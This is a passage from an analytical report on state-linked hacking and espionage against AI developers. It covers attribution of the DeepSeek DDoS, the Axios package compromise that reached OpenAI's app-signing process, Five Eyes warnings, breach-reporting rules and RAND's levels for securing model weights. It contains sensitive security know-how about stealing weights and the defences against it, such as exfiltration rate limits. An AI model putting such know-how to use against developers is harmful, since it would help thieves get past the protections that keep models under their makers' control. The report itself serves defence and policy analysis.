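Chinese state media quickly blamed the United States for the attack on DeepSeek. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, said the attack came from there, according to The Star's *Cyberattack on DeepSeek, including brute-force assault, started in US* (2025). Yeni Şafak's *Cyberattacks targeting DeepSeek originated in US, claims China's state media* (2025) quotes a cybersecurity expert who told CCTV that "all the attack IPs" were American.

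XLab's findings support this only for the password guessing. All the addresses in that part of the attack were in the United States, but half belonged to virtual private networks, whose users could have been anywhere. The requests imitating ordinary users came mostly from the United States, Singapore, the Netherlands, Germany and China. In *The Undercurrent Behind the Rise of DeepSeek* (2025), the Chinese security company NSFOCUS traced 20% of the attack infrastructure it observed to the United States, 17% to the United Kingdom and 9% to Australia.

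Even if every address in an attack were American, that would not show that the attacker was American. The victim of a reflection attack sees the addresses of the servers that answered the forged requests, and the victim of a botnet attack sees those of hijacked cameras and routers. The United States also has a large share of the world's servers, so American addresses appear in attacks by many different people. Chinese addresses are equally weak evidence of a Chinese attacker when the victim is an American company.

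XLab noted that the peak on 28 January, between 3 and 4 a.m. in Beijing, fell in the early afternoon on the American east coast. It was also evening in western Europe, and attackers can schedule such traffic in advance. XLab concluded only that the attack had "cross-border characteristics".

The attackers resumed within hours after DeepSeek moved its services to new internet addresses, which NSFOCUS took as a sign of a professional team. But DeepSeek had to publish the new addresses for its users' computers to find them, so an attacker only needed to look up the company's domain name again.

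One of the botnets, RapperBot, had an American operator. In August 2025, prosecutors charged Ethan Foltz, a 22-year-old from Oregon, with running it as a paid service, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Oregon man charged with administering “Rapper Bot” DDoS-for-hire Botnet*. A year later he signed an agreement to plead guilty to aiding and abetting computer intrusions, Lookout Eugene-Springfield (2026) reported. The Justice Department's announcement does not mention DeepSeek, but a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Slashdot's *Oregon Man Accused of Operating One of Most Powerful Attack 'Botnets'* includes it among the victims. NSFOCUS's *US Officials Claim to Have Gained Control of the RapperBot* also calls RapperBot one of the main participants in the attacks on DeepSeek.

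Foltz's nationality does not show who ordered the attack on DeepSeek. RapperBot's most frequent and lucrative customers extorted money from online businesses, including gambling operations based in China, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2025). The botnet is unlikely to have been a tool of the American government, because it also attacked addresses belonging to the US Defense Department, whose investigators later took control of it. Foltz admitted to wiping the logs about once a week, and the surviving attack data that prosecutors cite starts in April 2025, so his records may never show who paid for the January attack.

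The RapperBot case also indicates that large attacks of this type don't require a state. American prosecutors describe RapperBot as one of the most powerful botnets of its kind, yet Foltz said he ran it with one partner, whom he knew only by an online name. This weakens an argument that Chinese experts made at the time of the attacks. A 360 expert told Global Times that the attacks' scale and organisation showed that AI companies might face state-level opponents.

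Xiao saw a political motive, partly because HailBot's code contained text apparently meant to smear China. The text may reflect the programmer's politics, but customers who hire a botnet choose its targets and may not share those politics. XLab listed commercial competition, theft of technology and state-backed sabotage as possible motives for attacks on technology companies in general, but didn't choose one for DeepSeek. An extortionist, a competitor, a government or someone who disliked the company could have hired the botnets. On the scale of evidence for a state link, the case is "suspected" at most.

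A CCTV-affiliated account also carries less weight than a formal accusation by a ministry. China's Commerce Ministry officially complained in July 2026 about the distillation of Chinese models, but it accused companies of copying rather than a government of hacking.

### Chinese advice against travel to the United States

A month after the attacks on DeepSeek, the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. According to *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns* (Timsina, 2025), officials feared that travellers might reveal confidential information about China's progress, or that the United States might detain executives and use them as bargaining chips.

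There was no formal ban on travel to the US. GZERO Media's *China warns AI executives over US travel* reports that the warnings came from officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang, the province where DeepSeek and Alibaba are based. People who travelled anyway had to report in detail on their contacts when they returned, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Chinese Authorities Instruct AI Entrepreneurs to Avoid Visiting the US*. The same article compares the feared detentions to the case of Meng Wanzhou, a Huawei executive whom Canada arrested in 2018 at the request of the United States.

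All of this comes from the Journal's unnamed sources, and it describes what Chinese officials feared, which is not evidence that American agencies had approached anyone. The fear of leaks is still reasonable, because a Chinese researcher could reveal as much in conversation at an American conference as an American researcher could in Shanghai. American intelligence agencies also have an obvious reason to want to know how far Chinese developers have got.

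Keeping researchers at home would also make it harder for American companies to hire them. That may have been part of the purpose, but it isn't among the reported reasons.

### North Korean hackers and OpenAI's Mac apps

Axios, a free software package unrelated to the news outlet, lets programs send requests over the web. Developers download it more than 100 million times in a typical week. For about three hours on 31 March 2026, hackers who had taken over a maintainer's account distributed versions that installed a backdoor on computers that downloaded them.

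Google attributed the attack the same day to UNC1069, a North Korea-linked group that it considers financially motivated. Larsen, Lenz and colleagues (2026), in *North Korea-Nexus Threat Actor Compromises Widely Used Axios NPM Package*, explained that the backdoor was an updated version of malware the group had used before, and that someone had connected to the hackers' server through a private network connection UNC1069 had used in the past. A day later, Microsoft (2026) blamed Sapphire Sleet, its name for a North Korean state group that overlaps with UNC1069.

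Neither company stated how confident it was, and their conclusions are not fully independent because both examined the same server. Still, the malware was custom-made, and the two companies reached the same conclusion although they see different customers' systems. The case falls in the third grade of the scale, and the evidence is firmer than for the emails sent to OpenAI's staff in 2024.

On 10 April, OpenAI disclosed in *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) that one of its automated processes had downloaded and run a malicious version of the Axios package. The process signs OpenAI's Mac apps, including ChatGPT and the programming tool Codex, so that a Mac can check that they come from OpenAI. It had access to the signing certificate.

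OpenAI concluded that the hackers probably didn't get the certificate, based partly on when the malicious code ran and when the certificate became available to the process. It replaced the certificate anyway and told Mac users to update their apps by 8 May. It found no evidence that the hackers had reached user data or OpenAI's intellectual property, or had altered its software.

The hackers could have used the certificate to disguise malware as a ChatGPT app and attack OpenAI's users, but not to open model weights or research documents. A fake app would suit thieves looking for cryptocurrency, which Microsoft describes as the group's main interest.

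SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Impacted by North Korea-Linked Axios Supply Chain Hack* describes OpenAI, which used the Axios package, as one of many organisations affected. The hackers had targeted Jason Saayman, who maintains Axios, rather than OpenAI. They posed as the founder of a well-known company and invited him to a convincing Slack workspace. He said they had tailored the deception "specifically to me", according to The Hacker News (2026). OpenAI's process picked up the compromised version because OpenAI had not set it to wait before accepting new releases, which the company called a misconfiguration.

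OpenAI's statement doesn't name the attackers. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Identifies Security Issue Involving Third-Party Tool Axios* (2026) mentions the suspected North Korean link in a sentence that begins "According to OpenAI", which could suggest that the company had investigated who was responsible. The published evidence for that link comes from Google and Microsoft.

An indiscriminate attack can become a targeted one once the hackers see whose computers they have infected. Microsoft (2026) concluded with high confidence that in June 2026 the same group poisoned more than 140 packages belonging to Mastra, a toolkit for building AI agents. The malware searched victims' browsers for 166 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet and listed the programs on each computer. The hackers then installed a second backdoor on machines that seemed valuable. They could have taken a similar interest in OpenAI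 after the Axios attack, but there is no public evidence that they did.

The search for wallets suggests that the group chose Mastra for money rather than because it had become interested in AI. Microsoft mentions the group's interest in technology only where it relates to cryptocurrency.

Another poisoned package got further into OpenAI's systems in May 2026. In *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), OpenAI said that malware on two employees' computers had copied a limited number of credentials from internal source code repositories. It found no effect on other information or code, and did not link the attack to any state. It said such attackers target shared software tools "rather than any single company". Criminals also use this method. Larsen and colleagues mention a group, TeamPCP, that poisoned packages connected with several projects, including the AI tool LiteLLM,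 to steal credentials that could be used for extortion.

### Russia and Iran

None of the break-ins or attempted break-ins at AI developers described so far has a reported link to Russia or Iran. There may be reports of other cases, and either country may have made attempts that were never reported. In the closest Iranian case, hackers posed as journalists and scholars to reach foreign policy experts, who do not build AI.

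Russia and Iran have fewer companies than China that can train a leading model, so stolen training methods would probably be less useful to them than a finished model or foreign officials' chatbot conversations.

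## Warnings by Western security services about Chinese theft of AI technology

The Five Eyes is an intelligence partnership between the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. On 17 October 2023, the heads of its five domestic security services appeared together in public for the first time, in California, and accused China of stealing technology on an unprecedented scale. The services have since become more specific about whom they suspect and what they want companies and universities to do, but little of what they have published concerns AI developers.

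The speakers were Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI; Ken McCallum, head of Britain's MI5; Mike Burgess of the Australian Security Intelligence Organisation (ASIO); David Vigneault, then head of the Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS); and Andrew Hampton of the New Zealand Security Intelligence Service (NZSIS). The Hoover Institution (2023), a think tank at Stanford University, hosted the event and published a transcript.

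### What the five chiefs said about AI

Wray was the only one of the five who told the audience that China wanted to steal AI in particular. He listed AI first among the technologies that adversaries want, ahead of quantum computing, biotechnology, robotics and autonomous machines. He said America led the world in AI, so "the Chinese are keenly interested in stealing our AI".

Wray also warned that AI could help China exploit the personal and corporate data it had stolen and make its hacking programme more effective. He said that the programme was already the world's largest and that China had stolen more such data than any other country. These risks were a stronger reason to worry about theft in 2023 than they are now, because Chinese hackers can now use capable Chinese models instead. Wray offered no evidence for China's interest beyond America's lead, and he spent longer on how criminals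 and spies might use AI, for example to write malicious code or imitate a kidnapped child's voice.

McCallum said little on stage about how adversaries might use AI, to avoid giving "good ideas to bad people", but described how MI5 uses it to translate and search thousands of hours of secret recordings. He was more direct with journalists about why states want the technology. The Independent's *MI5 boss says Chinese espionage in UK on ‘epic’ scale* reports that he said states leading in AI, quantum computing and synthetic biology would "have the power to shape all our futures", and that authoritarian states were "laser-focused" on the opportunities.

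Burgess accused China of the "most sustained, scaled, and sophisticated theft of intellectual property" in history, but did not single out AI. He argued that the harm grows when China combines stolen designs with expertise gained through joint ventures and academic exchange. This applies well to AI, because someone who has stolen a developer's training code will get more out of it with help from a person who knows why the developer wrote it that way.

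Vigneault said China organises what it learns from foreign university research so that its armed forces can use it. Hampton talked mostly about sharing advice with companies, and mentioned that his service had just published a threat assessment that named China among the countries spying on New Zealand. Neither discussed the theft of AI.

### The cases they offered as evidence

RNZ's *Chinese agent caught infiltrating Australian research institution, spy chief claims* (2023) describes three examples the chiefs gave of Chinese theft or attempted theft. In the most recent, Chinese intelligence had recruited a genuine academic and sent them to an Australian research institution as a visiting professor, with money and a "shopping list" of information to collect. Burgess said that ASIO stopped the plot before it did any damage and that the professor had left the country. He did not name the professor,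 the institution or the field of research.

Burgess also described an Australian company that made something like a motion detector. At a conference, somebody offered to share information with an employee and plugged a USB stick into the employee's laptop. The stick installed malware, which hackers used to steal the company's designs once the laptop was back on the company's network. Chinese intelligence passed the designs to a state-owned enterprise that sold cheap copies. The company learned about the copies when customers returned broken ones to it.

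Wray's example was an American wind turbine company whose Chinese state-owned partner recruited one of its employees to steal its technology. This seems to be the case that CBS News describes in *Global intelligence leaders warn against China's technology theft*, in which a court convicted a China-based company and the victim laid off nearly 700 workers. Wray's example is the only one of the three that an outsider could check against court records.

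None of the examples is known to involve AI. One reason may be that large language models had only recently become commercially valuable, as ChatGPT had come out less than a year earlier. The FBI also didn't know about that year's breach of OpenAI's internal forum, which OpenAI had not reported to it, or about Linwei Ding's copying of Google's AI documents, which Google had not yet discovered. Wray may have had secret intelligence about other attempts, but he gave no public evidence for his claim about AI.

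### What MI5's 20,000 approaches show

The most widely repeated number from the event came from McCallum, who told CBS News that MI5 had seen "over 20,000 examples of that kind of disguised approach" to people in Britain. He was referring to Chinese agents who use false identities on professional networking sites. He said they targeted people who held security clearances or worked in "interesting areas of technology".

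It is unclear whether MI5 counted approaches or people. McCallum referred to approaches in the CBS interview, while The Independent reported that spies had tried to contact over 20,000 people. The number of people would be smaller than the number of approaches if some people were contacted more than once.

The period is also uncertain. Briefly's *China's power play*, an aggregator's copy of a Guardian story, says McCallum reported 10,000 approaches over the previous two and a half years. Both numbers could be right if 20,000 was a running total and half of those approaches came before that period. Over two and a half years, 10,000 approaches is about 11 a day, and 20,000 is about 22. One person with a few fake profiles could send that many messages. The total is therefore a better measure of how widely Chinese intelligence searched for contacts than of how much money or effort it spent.

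MI5 did not explain how it recognised a disguised approach. Real recruiters also write to engineers they have never met, and Chinese companies can legally hire British staff. MI5 would have had to link each profile to Chinese intelligence, perhaps through information from the networking site, intercepted messages or the supposed recruiter's later requests. If it relied on how suspicious a profile looked, the count could include real recruiters. The count also excludes any approaches that MI5 did not notice.

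The figure of 20,000 approaches is almost no help in estimating how many AI developers were targeted. "Interesting areas of technology" could include jet engines, medicines and computer chips, and many of the targets may have been civil servants with no technical knowledge. McCallum didn't indicate what share of the approaches went to people who worked on AI, or say how many people replied or gave anything away.

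MI5's figure for companies at risk is even less informative, because it covers the companies MI5 wanted to warn rather than those that spies had attacked. The Independent wrote that the service was trying to alert "tens of thousands" of potentially vulnerable British companies.

Other figures have similar limits. RNZ and CBS News reported the FBI's numbers from 2023. Al Jazeera's *MI5 chief says Russia and Iran behind rise in assassination plots* (2024) and Reuters (2025) reported increases that McCallum announced in his annual speeches. The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat* (2026) reported an Australian count of warnings.

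| Figure | Service and year | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| About 2,000 | FBI, 2023 | Active investigations into Chinese government efforts to steal information |
| Up about 1,300% | FBI, 2023 | Such investigations, over "several years" |
| Up 48% | MI5, 2024 | Investigations of threats from all states |
| Up 35% | MI5, 2025 | People under investigation over threats from all states |
| More than 4,400, up 80% | Australian Signals Directorate, 2026 | Warnings the agency issued in a year |

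The FBI's figures are consistent with one another. Wray said that the bureau had been opening a new China investigation about every 12 hours, or roughly 730 a year. With 2,000 open at once, each would last nearly three years on average, which is plausible for espionage. A 1,300% rise is a 14-fold increase, so if the total ended at 2,000, it started at around 140. Part of the increase could reflect the FBI's decision to assign more agents to China, and an investigation can end without the FBI finding a theft.

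MI5's two increases can't be multiplied together, because one is in the number of investigations and the other is in the number of people. Both figures include Russia and Iran, and neither separates technology theft from other threats such as assassination plots. None of the services has said how many of its cases involve AI.

### Advice to companies and universities

At Stanford, the five services launched principles for technology companies on knowing the threats and securing their environment, products, partnerships and growth. Britain turned these into Secure Innovation, a guide for start-ups and investors. The other four countries joined the campaign on 28 October 2024, according to ODNI's *Five Eyes Launch Shared Security Advice Campaign for Tech Startups* (2024). NZSIS's *Secure Innovation* explains that each country wrote its own guidance from the common principles.

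In *Five Eyes launch shared security advice campaign* (2024), from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, McCallum accused "sophisticated nation-state adversaries, like China" of trying to steal start-ups' intellectual property. The Government of Canada's *Five Eyes intelligence partners launch shared security advice initiative for tech companies* (2024) also lists researchers among the people the advice should protect.

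The services concentrated on start-ups because a small company can own valuable technology before it has anyone to protect it. Wray said this happens somewhere between "four guys in a garage" and a big, thriving business. A young AI company, for example, may have a few researchers with an original training method but no security staff.

McCallum said that making start-ups as hard to spy on as MI5 would be a "false victory" because it would stifle the openness they depend on. That is sensible for most companies, but the leading AI laboratories may hold model weights that a state would spend millions of dollars to steal, and basic precautions would not stop an operation of that size.

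It is hard to tell how much the guidance has helped. According to London Loves Tech, the NCSC said in 2024 that over 500 organisations had used it, which is under 3% of even 20,000 companies. The services have not published evidence that spies stole less from these organisations.

A British campaign called Trusted Research gave universities similar advice. McCallum said at Stanford that, according to an MI5 survey, 84% of the universities that received the guidance had changed how they made decisions. The universities reported this themselves, and a changed procedure does not necessarily stop a spy. McCallum's example of a risk to avoid was a doctoral student in advanced robotics whose sponsor is China's army. Vigneault said Canada had given its research funding bodies security guidelines, and he advised against hiring people from military-linked Chinese universities to work on cutting-edge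 technology.

The FBI relied more on personal contact. Each of its 56 field offices had someone responsible for dealing with universities, and some American universities had given the bureau office space, which Wray said would have been unthinkable a decade earlier.

Ward (2024) reported that the heads of Britain's MI5 and NCSC briefed the leaders of 24 universities, including Oxford and Cambridge, in April 2024. The government spoke of "foreign states" that covertly acquired British research, and announced a consultation on protecting it. Oliver Dowden, then deputy prime minister, mentioned a threat to frontier research "in the most sensitive sectors", according to The Record's *British intelligence moves to protect research universities from espionage*.

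In February 2026, the two services held another briefing for a larger audience, the heads of more than 70 universities. The Independent's *Universities and politicians briefed on China and Russia spy threat* says they heard how Chinese agents use LinkedIn and money to recruit staff and students, and how foreign states try to influence what universities research and teach. In June, British ministers said they were still supporting a team that advises researchers on the security risks of international projects, according to Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 4th June 2026* (2026).

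### From unnamed spies to a named institute

In November 2025, MI5 warned British parliamentarians about Chinese agents posing as recruiters. PBS reported that the alert identified two LinkedIn profiles, so recipients could check whether either had contacted them. MI5 sent the alert through the speakers of the two houses of Parliament and did not publish it.

The Five Eyes services published their first joint bulletin of this kind, *Safeguarding Our Secrets*, on 3 June 2026. The bulletin warned of thousands of job adverts from front companies that Chinese military intelligence had set up outside China, according to The Record's *Five Eyes warn Chinese spies are using job sites to recruit insiders*. According to CSIS's *Professional networking sites and online job platforms* (2026), intelligence officers or their associates pretend to work for consultancies, think tanks or recruitment firms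 and advertise for foreign policy or defence analysts. They then press successful applicants for non-public information, including unclassified material. NZSIS's *Joint Five Eyes Bulletin* says the agency first raised the problem publicly in 2024.

The bulletin described a spying method that could work on AI engineers, but it was mainly about government and military personnel. ICIJ's *Chinese spies are posing as recruiters to target officials and journalists* adds that academics and journalists were also targets. The CSIS announcement doesn't mention AI, and an advert for a defence analyst would probably not attract someone who trains language models. The spies seem to have wanted information about policy and military plans, as with the TA419 phishing emails.

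On 30 September 2026, MI5 published an espionage alert on its own for the first time. It accused the China General Technology Research Institute (CGTRI) of funding academic research for the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. AsiaOne's *UK accuses China of using academics to spy on AI* (2026), a Reuters story, reported that more than 100 academics in Britain had contributed to CGTRI projects on subjects including AI, cybersecurity, covert communications and hiding messages inside ordinary files.

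The alert is the services' most specific public warning about AI research at universities because it names an organisation, the intelligence service behind it and the research subjects. Outsiders can search the funding acknowledgements of published papers for the institute's name, although this would miss projects whose funding source was concealed. MI5 did not publish its evidence that the institute serves the ministry, so this report classes the state link as "asserted by a government". MI5 also did not say how many of the academics worked on AI.

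MI5 said the institute's main purpose was to fund research that "directly improves MSS technical capability for espionage", so the AsiaOne headline is misleading about what the ministry wanted. On this account, the ministry was paying academics to help it spy on others, for instance with better AI tools. It may also have learned about British AI research, but the alert does not describe the theft of a model or of a company's secrets.

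The advice was also much firmer than in 2023. According to *‘Imaginary and purely fabricated’* (Stan, 2026), MI5 told universities to review any work with the institute immediately. It also warned academics about two offences in the National Security Act 2023: acting in a way that they know, or reasonably ought to know, is likely to help a foreign intelligence service, and obtaining a material benefit from one. MI5 accepted that many academics had worked with the institute in good faith and that some may not have known it was paying for their research. Once MI5 had published the link, anyone who continued could less easily claim not to have known about it.

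American agencies also became more specific about AI companies that month, in an advisory on distillation that Townsend (2026) covers in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*.

German and Dutch agencies have joined some of these public accusations. In August 2025, they and agencies from eleven other countries signed an advisory that named three Chinese technology companies, according to NCSC (2025). The advisory was about a hacking campaign against computer networks, not the theft of AI.

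### AI in the annual threat speeches

The heads of MI5 and ASIO, McCallum and Burgess, each give a yearly speech on threats to their country. They have had to cover more violent threats as well as technology theft. In 2024, McCallum spoke of a "staggering rise" in assassination plots by Russia and Iran. *ASIO boss reveals multiple nations plotted to murder critics in Australia* (2025) reported similar warnings from Burgess, who also thought Russia might carry out sabotage in Australia.

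Both men continued to accuse China of theft. The New Arab's *MI5 chief says China a daily threat to UK's security* reported that in October 2025 McCallum listed the theft of technology secrets among China's activities. Burgess did not name China in a public lecture in Sydney later that year. When asked why, he contrasted ordinary spying with "wholesale intellectual property theft", which The Nightly's *Mike Burgess* treated as an accusation against Beijing. These remarks repeat the general claim from 2023 and add no new case involving an AI developer.

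In October 2026, news coverage of the services' warnings about AI was mostly about its use by attackers. *UK in ‘new era of national security’ as AI supercharges rising threats* (Ronald and Paton Walsh, 2026) reported McCallum's warning that AI could strengthen terrorists and hostile states. *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (Reuters, 2026) listed the development of AI as a threat alongside hostile states. Two weeks later, the Australian Signals Directorate, which is responsible for the country's cybersecurity, called AI an "unprecedented" threat because hackers and governments were using it to find weaknesses faster.

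Wray had already made this point in 2023. The services gave it more attention in 2026, probably because AI had become far better at hacking by then. This doesn't mean they had stopped worrying about theft, since a model that can find serious software flaws is also more worth stealing.

### Whether the warnings are reliable

Security services have an interest in making threats sound serious, since a worried government is more likely to give them money, staff and legal powers. The News International's *MI5 intelligence chief Ken McCallum issues stark warning over threats facing UK* (2026) reported that McCallum said MI5 now puts more into countering states than it did in the Cold War. Only MI5 has the information to judge whether the threat requires that much.

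Some of the warnings about China, though, were inconvenient for the services' own governments. Australia was repairing its relations with Beijing when Burgess spoke in California. The British government wanted more trade with China and had approved a very large Chinese embassy in London before MI5 published its alert on the institute. A service that only wanted to please ministers would have had reason to keep quiet, so it is more likely that the services believe their warnings. They could still be mistaken about how much of the spying concerns AI.

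Secrecy is a bigger problem, because outsiders can't test what the services believe. Courts sometimes provide a test, but in 2025 a British case against two men accused of spying for China collapsed just before trial, so no jury heard the evidence. Withholding names also encourages speculation. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, wrote that one of Burgess's speeches had "kicked off a guessing game" that may have obscured the message.

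The services answer that they can't publish many cases without exposing informants or their methods for detecting the spying. This justifies withholding more detail about the visiting professor in Australia, because Chinese intelligence might work out how ASIO found them. But the services could still explain their statistics. MI5 could say over what period it counted 20,000 approaches, and roughly what share went to people who work on AI, without identifying anybody.

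One of the chiefs, evidently Vigneault, said at Stanford that it was "not enough to cry wolf" and that the services had to give companies concrete examples. (The transcript credits this to Wray, but the speaker went on to describe a meeting with a business leader in Canada.) His service had shown the business leader that parts from Canada had ended up in Russian drones in Ukraine. AI companies may have had similar private briefings, and so may know of cases that the public doesn't.

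Another objection is that efforts against Chinese espionage have singled out people of Chinese descent. Civil rights groups and scientists made this complaint about the China Initiative, which the US Justice Department ran from 2018 to 2022 to counter economic espionage. Several of the initiative's cases against academics collapsed. At Stanford, Condoleezza Rice, the Hoover Institution's director, told Wray that early efforts had seemed to treat ethnic background as a reason for suspicion.

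Wray replied that the threat was the Chinese government and not Chinese people or Chinese Americans, who were often its victims. He described a student at an American university who praised the Tiananmen Square protesters. Within a day, Chinese security officers had visited the student's family in China. Burgess and Vigneault also warned against stigmatising people.

But Vigneault had said earlier in the discussion that Chinese legislation forces "any person of Chinese origin anywhere in the world" to support Chinese intelligence. That overstates China's National Intelligence Law, which requires Chinese organisations and citizens to cooperate. Many people of Chinese origin are citizens of other countries, and an employer who believed the statement might distrust a Canadian engineer because of their ancestry. A columnist at AALDEF, an Asian American legal defence group, was also sceptical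 of the broadcast of the chiefs' interviews and asked whether CBS had become "the sixth eye".

Chinese officials have denied all these accusations, usually in general terms. In 2023, Liu Pengyu, a spokesman for the embassy in Washington, rejected "groundless accusations and smears" and said that China was committed to protecting intellectual property. Arab News' *Five Eyes security alliance warns of Chinese espionage threat* (2026) reported that Beijing has repeatedly called such claims "pure fabrication and malicious slander".

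China has sometimes responded to American accusations with its own, for instance that American companies distil Chinese models. It was more defensive about MI5's alert on the research institute. The Chinese embassy in London called the allegations "imaginary and purely fabricated", formally protested and accused British intelligence of undermining academic cooperation. The last complaint has some merit, because a warning about prosecution could also deter academics from harmless Chinese projects. But in the remarks Reuters quoted, the embassy did not say who funds the institute or what it does.

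## What the public record leaves out

A state-linked attack on an AI laboratory becomes public only if somebody detects it, connects it to a government and discloses it, so there may have been many more attacks than the few published cases.

As an invented example, suppose state hackers break into AI developers 20 times. The developers detect 10 of the intrusions, and 2 of those eventually become public as the work of a state. The public then knows about a tenth of the intrusions.

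Nobody can run this calculation backwards, though, because many other totals also leave two known cases. The numbers in the table are invented too.

| Intrusions | Share detected | Share of those made public | Publicly known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | All | All | 2 |
| 5 | Four fifths | Half | 2 |
| 20 | Half | A fifth | 2 |
| 200 | A tenth | A tenth | 2 |

No one has published a measurement of these shares for AI developers, so the known cases don't show which row is closest to the truth.

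The lack of a confirmed public case of stolen model weights is hard to interpret for the same reason. At the rates in the first example, each theft would have a one in ten chance of becoming public, so the chance that six thefts all stayed secret would be 0.9⁶, or about 53%. If there had been no thefts, the lack of a public case would be certain. It is therefore about twice as likely with no thefts as with six, which is weak evidence that there were none. It is not evidence that thefts are happening in secret. Someone who takes it as a sign of skilful thieves would presumably also take a public case as a sign of thieves, so no evidence could change their mind.

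### How attacks stay out of public view

RAND interviewed 32 experts for its study of weight security, including six government specialists in information security. Many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. They were talking about attacks in general, not attacks on AI laboratories, but their statement is good evidence that many attacks go unpublished even after somebody has detected them and identified a state. Other attacks go undetected for years. RAND notes that this is true of most advanced hacking groups, and UNC6508 spent more than two years inside a university's systems.

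A victim can also detect an intrusion without recognising that a state was involved. State hackers who use common tools look like ordinary criminals, and once a company has locked them out, it has little reason to pay for a long investigation into who they were. If it decides early that the culprit was a lone hacker, as OpenAI did in 2023, it may never collect the evidence that could prove it wrong.

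Companies gain little by disclosing what they find. Disclosure can worry customers, invite lawsuits and show other attackers where to look, and it mainly helps other companies, including competitors, learn what to watch for. Investigators may also prefer to stay silent while they are still tracking the intruders.

Companies can admit failed attacks more easily than successful ones. OpenAI described the unsuccessful phishing emails of May 2024 in its own report within five months, but the public learned of the 2023 breach from anonymous sources more than a year after it happened. OpenAI did disclose that attackers stole credentials in May 2026, but this was easier to admit than most breaches because the attackers had not singled the company out. The published cases therefore probably make the laboratories' defences look better than they are.

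Security firms benefit from publishing because a report on a new hacking group is good advertising, but they can only report what they see. Proofpoint mainly sees its customers' email, and it was the first to describe the emails to OpenAI's staff, the TA419 invitations and the Roundcube attacks. As a result, phishing is over-represented among the known cases, and the outcome of an attempt is often unknown.

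Distillation is even easier to detect, because the developer has a record of every request. Nobody keeps a similar record of engineers' conversations with strangers at conferences. The workshop participants who considered human contact the most serious threat to unpublished methods may well be right, although there is no proven public case of a government recruiting someone inside an AI company. The number of published cases of each method is a poor guide to how often states use it.

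The known cases may also make the attackers seem less skilled than they are, because careless hackers are easier to catch. The hackers who emailed OpenAI's staff in 2024 used malware that security companies already knew. A team with new malware and fresh servers would have been more likely to go unnoticed.

A list of reported state attacks can omit many real ones and still include a few that were not state attacks. The 2023 OpenAI breach often appears in discussions of Chinese espionage, although the company believed that no government was involved. Journalists have also reported several cautious attributions as firm ones.

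### Duties to report a theft

Laws that require companies to report security breaches could make the record more complete, but most of the older ones protect personal data. Every American state requires companies to tell people when hackers have taken certain information about them. An unpublished training method is not personal data, so stealing only that does not trigger these laws. Newer rules cover AI developers or listed companies more directly, but none would clearly have applied to a breach like the one at OpenAI in 2023.

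California's SB 53, a law on the safety of the most advanced AI models, took effect in January 2026. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their exfiltration, counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. A foreign intelligence service could therefore copy a complete model and use it for years without the developer having to report the theft under this law.

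SB 53 would not have covered the 2023 breach even if it had been in force, because the hacker read conversations but did not reach the systems that held the models, and there is no sign that anyone was hurt. Reports filed under SB 53 are also exempt from California's public records law, though from 2027 the public is due to get an annual summary that omits company names. Large developers must separately publish a description of how they protect unreleased weights, so outsiders can learn more about a company's security policy than about its security failures.

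The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is stricter about theft. It is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which requires the makers of the most capable models to report serious incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. Under the code, a developer sends a first report within five days of learning that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the exfiltration of weights, even if nobody was injured.

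The 2023 breach would probably still have fallen outside the code, because it involved employees' discussions of the technology rather than a model. A cautious company might have reported it anyway, because the forum contained details of how the models worked. But the report would have gone to the EU's AI Office, which does not have to publish it. The code could therefore help officials learn about thefts without adding anything to the public record.

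The American rule for listed companies is the most likely of the three to lead to a public announcement. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator, adopted it in July 2023, and most companies had to comply from that December. A company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is "material", meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The attorney general can allow a delay if disclosure would endanger national security or public safety.

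Under this rule, Microsoft told investors in January 2024 that hackers it linked to Russia had read email belonging to senior leaders and other employees. Microsoft said the hackers were initially looking for what the company knew about them, so the case is not evidence of an interest in AI.

OpenAI was a private company in 2023, and its breach happened before the rule existed. Anthropic's shares have been on the stock market since November 2026, according to Constantin, so if someone broke into its internal forum today, its executives would have to judge whether investors would care. There is a good argument that they would, since much of the company's value depends on methods its competitors don't have. But executives who reasoned as OpenAI's did, that the hacker had taken nothing about customers or partners, might decide that the breach was not material. Even if they disclosed it, the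 rule would not require them to say who was behind it, only to describe its nature, scope, timing and effects.

### RAND's five security levels

Readers can also judge the danger by which attackers a laboratory could stop. RAND defined five security levels for systems that hold model weights, with each level including the protections of those below it.

| Level | Attacks the system can probably stop | Examples of the protection required |
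|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and attacks sent to everyone at random | A second proof of identity at login, basic staff training |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, security tests by outsiders |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Access to weights only through software that makes copying harder, monitoring for insider threats |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state services | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
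| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Beyond what RAND thought possible in 2024 for a model that interacts with the internet |

The hardware limit at level four works because the weights are so large. If a machine can send out only 10 kilobytes a second, copying one terabyte of weights from it takes more than three years. A chatbot's answers are short, so a limit can slow a thief much more than it slows a user. But a service with millions of users sends out a lot of text, so its developer would need a higher limit or many separate machines.

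Developers have not always met the requirements of even the lower levels. *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, mentions that developers sometimes still stored weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops. Storing a copy of the weights on a laptop would fail the storage requirement for level two.

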